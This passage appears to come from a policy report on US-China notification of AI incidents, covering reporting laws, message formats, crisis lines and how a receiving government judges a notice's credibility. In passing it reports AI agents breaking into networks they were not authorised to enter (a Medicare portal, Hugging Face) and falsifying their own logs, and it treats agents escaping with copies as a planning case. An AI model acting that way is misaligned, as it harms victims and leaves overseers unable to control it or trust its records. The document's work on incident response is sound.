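| New York, RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents involving frontier models | The state government | About 72 hours | From January 2027 |
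| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but the code is voluntary |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Cyber incidents above the lowest grade, with or without AI | Sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure; cyberspace offices for most others | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Yes |
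| China, 2025 national emergency plan | AI security incidents, among many other emergencies | Government bodies | None specific to AI | Yes |

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for AI systems classed as high-risk. The EU has postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

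SB 53 makes the developer of the model responsible for reporting, while the Chinese measures make whoever runs the affected network responsible. If the intrusion is serious enough, the electricity company has to report it within an hour. The American developer has 15 days, or no duty to report at all if the event falls below California's threshold. Beijing would probably know about the intruder long before Washington did, and would be asking questions that American officials couldn't answer.

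The Chinese rules may work less well in the other direction. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into an American hospital while the laboratory's own network ran normally, the laboratory might have no clear duty to report it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require companies to report to the government, but according to Wei and Heim, the requirement covers "illegal content". *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), published by AI Imperative 2030, a group that wants the United States to win the AI race, reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones publish detailed information on new risks. This is weak evidence of what Chinese companies tell their regulators in private.

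Shorter deadlines would help less than they appear to. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour limit from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, still 57 days after the break-in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI now wants the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such a rule would address the longest part of the delay, the time before 12 August. It would also cover events like the Medicare break-in, which harmed nobody and so falls well below the present threshold.

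Companies object that short deadlines produce bad reports. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That is a fair objection to requiring a full explanation within 24 hours, but not to requiring an alert. SB 53 lets a company amend its report later, and the report need only include the date, a short plain statement of the event, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Washington could write a first notice to Beijing with little more information than that.

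### From a state office to a foreign capital

SB 53 doesn't require California to tell the federal government anything. In the text published by Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general "may" send it a report after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Congress has passed no equivalent law, so the federal government, which would sign any agreement with China, has no general right to the reports it would need.

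A federal agency could close part of this gap without waiting for Congress. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rule if the federal standard is at least as strict and is aimed at catastrophic risk. A company that opts to follow the federal standard breaks California law if it fails to do so. An agency could therefore issue guidance asking for reports within 24 hours, and California would enforce it against every company that opted in, though companies could choose to keep California's 15-day deadline instead.

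None of the laws in the table requires a government to pass a report to a foreign state. SB 53 lists who may receive a report, and foreign governments are not on the list. Its 24-hour clause mentions an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" but doesn't specify whether that could be a foreign authority when the people in danger are abroad. Under the Chinese measures, reports go to higher authorities within the state. The EU goes furthest, because Article 78 of its AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. A notification agreement between the United States and China would need a similar permission in each country's law, or officials could refuse to send a notice because it contains a company's secrets.

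Countries may also start demanding reports directly from foreign companies. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and Australia is considering a mandatory scheme.

Once a report reaches Washington, the decision to notify can stall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Intelligence agencies will want to check that the intruder isn't one of theirs, and may not be free to tell other departments what they find. The Treasury may not want to disclose an embarrassing accident to Beijing a week before trade talks. If every department has to approve the notice, it can't go out until the slowest one has done so. It would be safer to let one official send the bare facts and have the other departments argue over the follow-up. Even then, the line can be slow. Karson and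 Koh point out that the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

### Unit, command and ministry

The armed forces have an advantage over companies in reporting accidents to the government, because they own their systems, have officers on duty all night and have no commercial reason to withhold the facts. But each step up the chain of command adds secrecy.

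When a drone stops obeying, its unit must work out whether the cause was jamming, hacking, crew error or a software fault. The contractor that wrote the software may be the only one able to tell, and its engineers need clearance to see the mission data. The commander also has reasons to call the incident a routine technical failure, since that reflects less badly on the unit and attracts fewer questions.

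The regional command sees the wider danger, such as a rival's ships near the drone's path. It may have to keep the purpose of the flight secret, and the officers who know the purpose may not know how the software works. Ministry officials have to decide what they can tell a rival, often without access to all the facts. In China the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, not the defence ministry, so the ministry has to get the facts it gives foreigners from another body.

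The civilian reporting laws would not help here, so each military would have to set its own internal deadline. It would also have to agree in advance on a few facts that a regional command can release without a secrecy review, such as where the drone is and whether it is armed, because clearing them after an accident could take longer than the accident itself.

### Whether domestic reporting has to come first

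The Medicare case supports Paul Triolo's view that both governments first need rules requiring companies to report. Suppose the portal had been Chinese, and Beijing had asked Washington in July whether an American agent was responsible. Washington would have answered honestly that it knew of none, then had to retract that answer in September. Beijing would have had good reason to doubt the next denial, even if it was true. Karson and Koh want to open a channel now, but they accept that poor knowledge at home could cause confusion or misperception.

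They still want the two governments to improve domestic reporting while setting up the channel. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers also recommend working on both at once. They expect voluntary sharing by American companies to be insufficient and want a plan for making it mandatory. They also want the US government to discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries.

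The Hugging Face case gives those who favor opening the line early an argument that they don't make. OpenAI identified its agents' part in the attack with the help of evidence from the victim. A line to Beijing would bring Washington similar evidence, making up for some of what companies fail to detect or report. If the two governments waited for good domestic reporting before opening the line, they would lack the line in the years when they most needed it.

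Triolo's point is stronger against a binding duty than against a line. A government that promises to report accidents within hours, with no means of learning about them, will soon look dishonest. The United States and China could open the line at once, with questions and voluntary notices, and let the binding duty begin on a fixed later date. A fixed date is better than waiting until both sides declare themselves ready, because either could put that off for ever. The agreement would then need a clause on what each government must do at home in the meantime, for example:

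> Each Party shall require companies that develop or operate AI systems under its jurisdiction to report to it any event that may be covered by this agreement, within twenty-four hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect one. Each Party shall ensure that its officials may lawfully give the other Party the facts that a notice requires.

This clause would prohibit a government from arranging not to hear about accidents, which the central article alone would not do. The American side would find the clause harder to accept than the Chinese side would, since it would probably require Congress to act. The clause also can't make a company notice what its agents are doing, so a delay like the 54 days in the Medicare case would still be possible.

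## Writing and sending the notice

Once the facts reach the American contact point, its duty officer has to turn them into a message that a duty officer in Beijing can act on. Nobody will have the full story yet, so the sender first gives notice with a few facts, then sends updates, and then a closing report when the event is over.

The first notice can be very short. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert and needed to tell Moscow why. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a written message through the State Department. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) quotes its two sentences. One gave the new alert level, and the other began, "This is not directed at Russia". Armitage reported a change the Russians would have noticed anyway and ruled out the worst explanation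 for it.

Each notice should say when the next one will come, and the sender should send it on time even if there is nothing new to report. A Chinese commander who has heard nothing for an hour can't tell whether the Americans are still working on the problem. Updates also need serial numbers and a separate line for corrections, because some early facts will turn out to be false. If the receiver has to compare two messages to find a correction, the change will look like an attempt to hide a mistake.

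The closing report gives the cause, if the sender has found it, and explains how the event ended and what the sender has changed. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for NIST distinguish incident reporting, which informs an authority after the event, from incident response, which contains the damage as it happens. The closing report is incident reporting and could reasonably take thirty days, but the first notice has to come early enough for the receiver to respond.

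Lawyers in both capitals will ask whether a notice admits fault. When the European Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models, it said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether this will hold in practice. A notification agreement could settle the point in one sentence, so that duty officers don't have to argue about it during an incident.

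### What to include and what to leave out

| Field | What the receiver needs | What the sender can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The event in two or three sentences, and whether the government ordered it | The purpose of the mission or test; guesses about the cause |
| Where | Position, course and speed, or the networks an agent has reached and the addresses it is using | The craft's base; the layout of the company's own network |
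| When | When it began and when the sender last checked the facts | Nothing |
| Kind of system | "Unarmed uncrewed boat" or "AI agent run by a company" | Control software; an unreleased model's name, abilities and training |
| Containment | Contained, partly contained or not contained, and what the sender is doing | How the shutdown method works |
| What the receiver may see | Radar contacts, radio signals, log-ins, account names | How the sender is tracking the system |
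| Request | Confirm receipt, keep clear, keep the logs | Nothing |

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents begins in much the same way, with the nature, time and place of the accident. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, the unofficial memo with the 48-hour limit, also lists the nature of the failure, containment, impact and follow-up measures. It adds a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Beijing can usually read the card of a released American model online. The card of an unreleased model would give a rival a good summary of that model, and engineers trying to expel an agent from their network don't need the card.

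Software flaws are harder to handle. If an agent got in through an unknown flaw, the victim has to close it, but the victim's government could also use it against others. The sender can name the program to disconnect without explaining how the flaw works. This keeps the flaw secret for a few days at most, because a good research team will then know where to look. The sender should therefore warn the program's maker at the same time.

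Karson and Koh would keep attribution and intelligence exchange off the channel. This limit also protects the sender, because the receiver can't use a notice about a boat to demand to know what it was doing there.

### A sample notice

In this invented case, an uncrewed American boat in the South China Sea stops responding to its operators at 14:02. Six minutes later it turns towards a group of Chinese navy ships 24 nautical miles away. At 20 knots, it would reach them at 15:20.

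> AI NOTICE 3, MESSAGE 1. URGENT. ALL TIMES UTC.
>
> Sent: 9 March 2027, 14:20, by the duty officer at the United States contact point.
>
> What happened: An uncrewed boat of the United States Navy stopped answering its operators at 14:02. At 14:08 it turned towards ships of your navy. The United States Government did not order the turn. We do not know the cause.
>
> Where: At 14:20 the boat was at 17°30′ N, 116°00′ E, on course 270 at 20 knots. Your nearest ship is 20 nautical miles ahead of it. The boat could reach that ship at 15:20.
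>
> Kind of system: The boat is a grey uncrewed surface craft, 12 metres long. It can steer itself. It carries no weapons or explosives.
>
> Containment: The boat is not contained. We are sending stop commands every minute. A helicopter will reach the boat at about 14:45, and its crew will try to disable the engine.
>
> What you may see: The boat may appear as one small radar contact on a steady course, with navigation lights on. One helicopter will approach from the east and stay at least 5 nautical miles from your ships.
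>
> Request: Confirm receipt now. Tell your ships and keep them clear of the boat's course. If the boat comes within 2 nautical miles of a ship and you disable or sink it, we will not treat that as a hostile act.
>
> Next message: 14:35, or sooner if the boat stops or changes course.

This notice goes out 18 minutes after the loss of contact and gives the Chinese ships an hour's warning. It can go out that quickly only if the basic facts need no secrecy review. At 14:35 a second message reports that the boat is 15 nautical miles from the nearest ship. The helicopter crew stops the boat's engine at 14:48, about 11 nautical miles from the ship. A third message follows, requesting that the Chinese ships leave the boat alone until the Americans can collect it. The request matters because the Chinese navy seized an American uncrewed underwater vehicle in the South China Sea in 2016. According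 to Pacific Forum (2022), the two sides apparently didn't use their military hotline in that case.

American admirals would probably object most to the sentence about sinking the boat, since it gives a rival permission to destroy their property. Without that sentence, a Chinese captain with an unknown craft approaching his ship has to guess how Washington will respond if he fires. The two governments would have to agree on the wording beforehand, because nobody could approve it in 18 minutes. If the boat were armed, the notice would have to include that too, or Beijing would have no reason to believe the next one.

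Both sides can translate most of this text in advance, apart from the numbers and places. That would also prevent some poor word choices. A translator in a hurry might render "contained" as 遏制 (*ezhi*), which Chinese officials also use for American efforts to hold China back. A safer translation is 控制 (*kongzhi*), meaning "under control".

### The same form for a frontier model

A notice about an AI agent in a Chinese electricity company would have the same headings, but the sender would know less. An agent has no single position, and the sender can't predict when it will do damage. Until the American intelligence agencies have checked their own operations, an honest first notice can only report that the government has found no order and is still checking. Three of the fields might read:

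> Containment: Partial. The company stopped the agent on its own servers at 09:40. There may be copies elsewhere.
>
> What you may see: Log-ins since 7 March from the four addresses listed below, and a new administrator account called "svc-maint2".
>
> Request: Please block the four addresses, keep your logs, and name an engineer the company's staff can call today. You may delete any copy on machines in your territory, but please save an image of it first.

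The permission to delete copies corresponds to the permission to sink the boat, but it does not extend across the border. If a Chinese team followed the agent back into the company's servers, it would be breaking into an American network, and Washington might find that intrusion as hard to interpret as Beijing found the first.

### The two telephone lines

The United States and China already have two crisis lines, but officials use them for talking rather than sending forms. The 1998 hotline connects the presidents. President Clinton hoped it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice", according to Pacific Forum. Little is public about how the two staffs arrange a call, but they would presumably have to find and brief both leaders and bring in interpreters before anyone in the Chinese fleet heard about the boat.

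The Defense Telephone Link connects the US and Chinese defence ministries. Patterson reports in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* that the two sides agreed in February 2008, after years of talks, to set it up. Baker (2008) reports in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* that Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call that April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion. To use the link, one capital asks the other for a call or videoconference between senior officials on encrypted lines, according to Setopati.

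The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out a voluntary procedure for arranging a call. The side that wants the call proposes it in writing, with the names and titles of both speakers, the reason, and a preferred and an alternative time. For ordinary calls it should give 48 hours' notice, which is the rule Karson and Koh cite, but in a crisis either side may request a call without notice. The other side should answer yes or no within 24 hours, and the text sets no shorter limit for a crisis. If the official requested is unavailable, either side may propose someone else.

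A 24-hour wait is too long when a runaway boat is an hour away. The request form has a line for the reason but none for the craft's position. The two defence ministries could easily fix this by adding a notice's fields to the written request, which would give Beijing the facts before anyone had agreed to talk.

A link between regional commanders would be closer to the ships. Admiral Samuel Paparo of the US Indo-Pacific Command held a video call with the head of China's Southern Theater Command in September 2024. But according to the journal The Watch, this and other recent military talks had not produced a reliable crisis link.

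### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Washington and Moscow have a better model for sending notices. They signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* on 15 September 1987. The centres opened in April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centres to also exchange information on nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). But the Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower, purely nuclear role. Under *Protocol I to the Agreement*, the centres took over sending the missile launch notices the two countries had promised each other in 1971.

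A notice begins with the agency that has the facts. An officer at the centre puts them into the format the treaty prescribes, and communications staff send the text over a dedicated secure link. An officer at the other end translates it at once and distributes it to the agencies that need it. The centres are staffed at all hours and test the link with each other every two hours. Because the treaties authorise the notices in advance, no senior official has to telephone the other side. The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires, as Armitage did.

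Frequent routine notices keep the staff in practice. Gottemoeller and Zhukov count 2,073 notices that the American centre exchanged under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) reports that the centre also handles notices about international cyber incidents. There were only 26 cyber messages in the six years to 2022, and AI notices would probably be just as rare, at least at first. Staff at a new office that handled only AI notices would spend most of their time waiting, whereas officers at the existing centre would send an unfamiliar AI notice the same way they routinely send missile notices.

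The centre would need some changes. In 2020 its officers worked in six languages, and the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* page doesn't list Chinese among them. A bill in Congress would give the centre a firmer legal basis and require it to keep a 24-hour watch. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, its work would include notices under "confidence-building arrangements", a phrase that could cover an AI agreement without new wording.

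The larger problem is on the Chinese side. China has experience exchanging missile launch notices with Russia, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe its government as unaccustomed to routine messages that superiors don't constantly oversee. A Chinese duty officer who needed permission to confirm receipt could use up most of the hour the boat has. The agreement should therefore let duty officers on both sides confirm receipt and forward a notice on their own authority.

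### Forged messages and the CATALINK design

Someone who wanted a clash at sea, or wanted Chinese ships to hold their fire, would have good reason to forge a notice. AI tools can imitate a minister's voice, and anyone who has seen the form can copy it. A dedicated link between two staffed offices is hard to imitate, but the rules for the Defense Telephone Link allow non-secure communications when the link is down, and these are easier to fake. A receiver who gets a notice this way should call back on a number that the two sides exchanged in person, never on one given in the message.

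CATALINK is a more ambitious design for a line that would survive even a nuclear war. *Last Chance* (2020), from the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, describes its two parts. One is the Puck, a small computer that only sends and receives short encrypted messages. The other is a mesh network, in which many devices relay each other's traffic so that a message can take another route when some fail. Each government could build its own Puck from open designs, down to the processor, so it wouldn't have to trust a rival's hardware.

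To authenticate messages, the two sides would exchange secret keys at a meeting before any crisis. The Puck uses the secret key to encrypt a message and to detect whether anyone has altered it, and the sender gets a read receipt only once the other Puck has decrypted the message. The operator also logs in with a password and a physical security key, and a cloned voice would not help an impostor get past any of these checks.

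If Washington and Beijing authenticate notices with a shared key, Beijing can be sure that a notice came from Washington but can't prove it to anyone else, because Beijing could have used the same key to produce the message itself. Public-key signatures, which only the sender can make, would provide that proof, but governments worried about leaks may prefer to do without it.

The designers estimated that it would take about ten minutes at best to start the device and write, send, decrypt and read a message. The boat would cover more than three nautical miles in that time. Sets of messages translated in advance would shorten the process.

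CATALINK was still a concept in May 2025, according to *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025). Experts at a workshop on its design had warned that widely spread networks might not connect without common standards. An AI hotline has little need for a network built for nuclear war. CATALINK's separate device and keys are more useful, because an agent loose in a government's systems might be able to read or alter ordinary email. But no part of the design would make anyone answer a message. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) lists institutional failures separately from operational, accidental and adversarial ones, and Beijing's past failure to answer on the existing lines looks institutional.

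### Civilian or military contact points

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with frontier AI companies. State has the diplomats and already runs a round-the-clock centre. CAISI has testing agreements with the leading laboratories, so its staff should know whom to call when an agent escapes. The director could come from State and the deputy from CAISI, much as a diplomat directs the nuclear centre with a military officer as deputy.

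For China, Karson and Koh suggest pairing the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator. The Foreign Ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who also heads its arms control department, but the ministry lacks technical expertise. The Cyberspace Administration has that expertise and is close to the political leadership, so they also consider letting it lead.

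Civilian offices suit accidents that begin in companies, and they may keep working when Beijing breaks off military contacts. For the boat, though, the armed forces have the facts, the ships and the authority to hold fire, and each civilian office the notice passes through adds minutes of delay. In 1995 Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket. The notice never reached the Ministry of Defence, and when Russian radar detected the rocket, President Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world.

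The two governments can have the advantages of both civilian and military channels if every notice goes to one civilian contact point, which must forward anything about a craft or weapon to the military command at once, without assessing it. The sender's military could also send the same numbered text directly to its counterpart. Ships' crews would then still learn about a boat, for example, if only one copy arrived.

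Karson and Koh also mention a three-tier framework for when and how to use the channel, but their provisional post doesn't describe the tiers. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum's categories, which suggest one possible version. Specialists would exchange information routinely, much like the standing ties between technical experts that Brookings recommends. Duty officers would send notices when an accident met the trigger. If a notice left questions that only senior officials could settle, such as whether a Chinese captain may sink the boat, those officials would use the telephone lines, already having the facts from the notice.

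## Judging a notice when it arrives

A duty officer in Beijing has a message from Washington about the agent in the electricity company's network. It came over the right line with the right key, so Washington did send it. The American government states that a company's test went wrong and that officials have found no order for the intrusion. An attacker who wanted a few more hours inside the network would send the same message. The officer can't know what happened in Washington, but can ask how often such a message would follow a real accident and how often it would follow an attack.

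### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule combines those two frequencies with how likely the officer thought an attack was before the message came. The officer adjusts that estimate according to how much more often such messages follow accidents than attacks. All the numbers here are invented.

Before any notice, Chinese officials expect 40 of 100 intrusions like this one to be deliberate attacks and 60 to be accidents. If Washington sends notices after 80% of accidents and, as cover, after 10% of attacks, they will receive 48 true notices and 4 false ones. An attack therefore lies behind only 4 of the 52 notices, or about 8%. Washington stays silent after the other 12 accidents and 36 attacks, so silence raises the chance of an attack from 40% to 75%.

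| Assumption | Accidents notified | Attacks notified | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest senders usually notify, attackers seldom do | 80% | 10% | 8% | 75% |
| Attackers often send cover notices | 80% | 60% | 33% | 57% |
| The sender's government seldom hears of accidents | 30% | 10% | 18% | 46% |
| Notices follow accidents and attacks equally often | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |

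If attackers send cover notices 60% of the time, a notice still helps, but it leaves a one-in-three chance of an attack. Few governments would stop worrying about their power grid at those odds.

If the American government hears of so few accidents that it reports only 30% of them, a notice lowers the chance of an attack to about 18%, because false notices make up a larger share of the few that arrive. Silence should raise it only from 40% to 46%. But Beijing can draw that conclusion only if it knows how little Washington hears. If it assumes that Washington is meeting its duty and reports 80% of accidents, it will put the chance of an attack at 75% after the same silence. A duty to notify therefore makes silence look suspicious even when the silent government doesn't know about the accident. Such ignorance is probably not rare, given that OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare break-in.

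Each government should therefore tell the other, when the agreement starts and at every review, what its companies must report and which accidents it would probably miss. The receiver should also use the line to ask before concluding anything from the absence of a notice.

The starting figure matters as much as the notice. If a crisis over Taiwan had already led Chinese officials to put the chance of an attack at 80%, a notice under the most favourable assumptions in the table would lower that only to 33%. Their starting figure may also be higher than Americans expect when a company is involved. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote a finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. An official who thinks this way won't be very reassured to hear that a company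 was responsible.

The example also leaves out spying. The most likely false notice probably comes from a government that would rather blame a company for an operation that its intelligence agency has lost control of or the victim has discovered. The claim of an accident would be a lie, but the intrusion wouldn't be the start of a war. A receiver that catches the lie still has to decide whether it is facing spying or the start of a war.

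### Why a denial alone is weak evidence

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the receiver learns more when the two want similar things.

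According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything and be believed if both sides want the same outcome, but its message conveys no information if one side's gain is always the other's loss. An accident notice falls between these extremes, because Washington would like Beijing to hold its fire whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. The notes add that when a sender's wishes don't depend on the truth, all the messages it actually sends must serve it equally well. If a denial had no drawbacks for the sender and reliably led to restraint, every attacker would send one, and Beijing would stop believing it. So the 10% in the example is realistic only if something discourages attackers from sending cover notices.

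People don't always behave as the theory predicts. In laboratory games that Walter and a co-author ran, costless threats deterred opponents in the early rounds. Threats differ from denials, but the result suggests that costless messages may influence officials more than they should.

### Details, help, timing and record

Some parts of a notice are more credible than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses, so the sender can withhold facts but can't lie about them. The sample notice about the runaway boat contains both kinds of statement. Beijing has to take Washington's word that nobody ordered the turn, but a Chinese radar can confirm the boat's position, course and speed within a minute.

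Accurate details show that the sender knows about the event, but an attacker would know about it too. Details are stronger evidence of an honest notice when an attacker would want to hide them, such as an administrator account that the electricity company hasn't found yet. In the earlier case where attackers often send cover notices, 48 notices were true and 24 were false. If Chinese engineers can confirm such details in 36 of the true notices and 6 of the false ones, the chance of an attack falls from 33% to 14% when a notice is confirmed and rises to 60% when it isn't. But 12 of the 30 unconfirmed notices are honest, and honest mistakes are likely when the system has falsified its own logs, as VOA reported of the agents at Hugging Face. The receiver should therefore ask for a correction before it concludes that the sender lied.

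Help in stopping the system is stronger evidence that a notice is honest, because an attacker loses far more by giving it than an honest sender does. If Washington lets Chinese ships sink the boat, it gives up a weapon if the notice is a lie, but only a craft it already can't control if the notice is true. Sharing the addresses an agent is using is similar evidence once the victim blocks them. An attacker could still sacrifice one visible copy of the agent and keep the others, so the engineers should go on searching. They should also look at what the sender asks for. Blocking an address or keeping clear of a boat protects the receiver, but a request to lower its defences while the sender deals with the problem should make the receiver suspicious.

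Researchers in international relations call such measures costly signals. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes them as pledges or actions for which a government pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good. CSET distinguishes four kinds, which would look something like this in an AI agreement:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Possible use with notices |
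|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | A promise to publish the closing report |
| Sunk costs | At the start | A contact point with staff at all hours |
| Installment costs | In the future, bit by bit | Continued answers to the receiver's questions |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to earn some back | Withdrawing all boats of the same type until engineers find the fault |

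A well-staffed contact point shows that a government takes notices seriously, but it does little to separate true notices from false ones, because the government has paid for it whether or not a notice is true. The other three kinds of signal would be harder on a government that was lying. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, tested all four kinds in experiments. Each could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. If that holds outside the laboratory, withdrawing the boats for a week would add more to Washington's credibility than a public promise with equally low costs.

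Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States gained by it. They are writing about promises not to use advanced AI to threaten another country's survival, where the gain from cheating could be enormous. A government would usually gain less from a false accident notice, so even a modest loss of reputation might deter it from sending one.

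A notice that arrives before the receiver has detected anything is also more believable, because an attacker who depends on surprise would lose it by sending a notice. Once the Chinese engineers have found the intruder, the attacker loses nothing by denying an attack. But an attacker might announce an "accident" early so that Chinese ships let the boat come closer. An early notice is convincing mainly when it also gives the receiver the means to stop the system.

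A record of honesty can make even a bare denial somewhat credible. *The Might of the Pen* (2003) models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other repeatedly. In this model, a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and to get what it wants in the near future, which gives states a reason to be honest now. The two governments have no such record on AI yet. At the low rates estimated earlier, from five notices a year to one every two years, collecting ten would take between two and twenty years. Optional notices about smaller events would speed this up. But Patell and Guest point out that a country's intentions can change with its personnel, so a new administration in Washington couldn't count on inheriting the trust its predecessor had earned.

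A false denial made in ignorance would damage the record too, since it looks much like a bluff when the truth comes out.

In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua argues that the mechanism doesn't require the two countries to build strategic trust first. He is right about the parts of a notice that the receiver can check, but the first few notices probably won't be enough by themselves to persuade anyone of the rest.

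### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

A truthful notice is useless if the people watching the screens never see it. This happened with the research rocket mentioned earlier, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from Andøya in northern Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators had not seen the notice and thought the rocket might be an American missile.

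Norway had given notice five weeks earlier, on 21 December 1994, when its Foreign Ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three rockets due to be launched between 15 January and 10 February. The ministry gave the hours when the rockets might fly and the areas where their stages would fall, asked the embassies to inform their governments, and added that no reply was necessary. Norway therefore could not know whether the embassies had passed the information on.

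Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), but this one was much larger, about the size of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. The letter named the type of rocket without mentioning the resemblance. Most accounts blame the Russian bureaucracy for losing the letter. It is also possible that the letter arrived and that, after hundreds of harmless launches, nobody noticed this rocket was different.

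The radar crew passed the alarm to a general on duty, who sent it to the highest levels. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* suggests that he may have feared an electromagnetic pulse from even a single missile. The museum quotes Nikolay Devyanin, a Russian specialist on the warning system, as saying that the duty officers followed their instructions because they had no time to ask their superiors for advice and didn't want to become scapegoats, as others had after a German teenager landed a small plane in Red Square in 1987.

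Accounts differ on what happened next. President Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The briefcase connects the Russian president to his commanders. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the competing accounts. One former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, gave it three out of ten. He thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believes the alert reached the briefcase, though it reportedly did not reach the missile bases. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia never officially disclosed the details, and that its military insisted the system had stopped the alarm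 at the right time.

Podvig's low score seems closer to the truth than the CIA official's claim, because he adds that the Russian system isn't designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. But even by his account, the crew had to work out from radar what Norway had explained in December.

In January 1999 Norway again gave notice before launching a research rocket, and the Russian military treated the launch as routine. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* credits better communication between the Russian foreign and defence ministries, and perhaps better computers. Memories of the 1995 launch probably helped too.

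For an AI agreement, the Norwegian case suggests a rule about distribution inside the receiving government. It goes further down the ranks than the 1963 hotline memorandum, which required prompt delivery only to the head of government:

> Each Party shall deliver a notice immediately and unaltered to the watch officers and network operators who may detect the event, and shall tell the sender when they have received it.

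In the electricity case, those operators work for a company and may have no security clearance. The sender can help by keeping secrets out of the first notice. It should also point out anything unusual about the event. Otherwise, after nineteen notices about unarmed stray boats, the receiver might mistake a notice about an armed one for another routine case.

### What the receiver has to decide

The first and easiest decision is to confirm receipt. Doing so doesn't mean accepting the sender's explanation, and a standard reply can make that clear: "We have your notice. Our engineers have it. We are checking." Without a reply, the sender doesn't know whether to repeat the message, call someone more senior or assume the worst.

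Next the receiver has to check the notice, beginning with its own evidence. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. If Chinese officials suspect an attack because an AI tool flagged one, they should have a person look at the underlying data before they weigh any notice against it. If an AI agent may have altered the logs on the machines it entered, the better evidence is in records it couldn't reach, such as those of the telecommunications company that carried its traffic.

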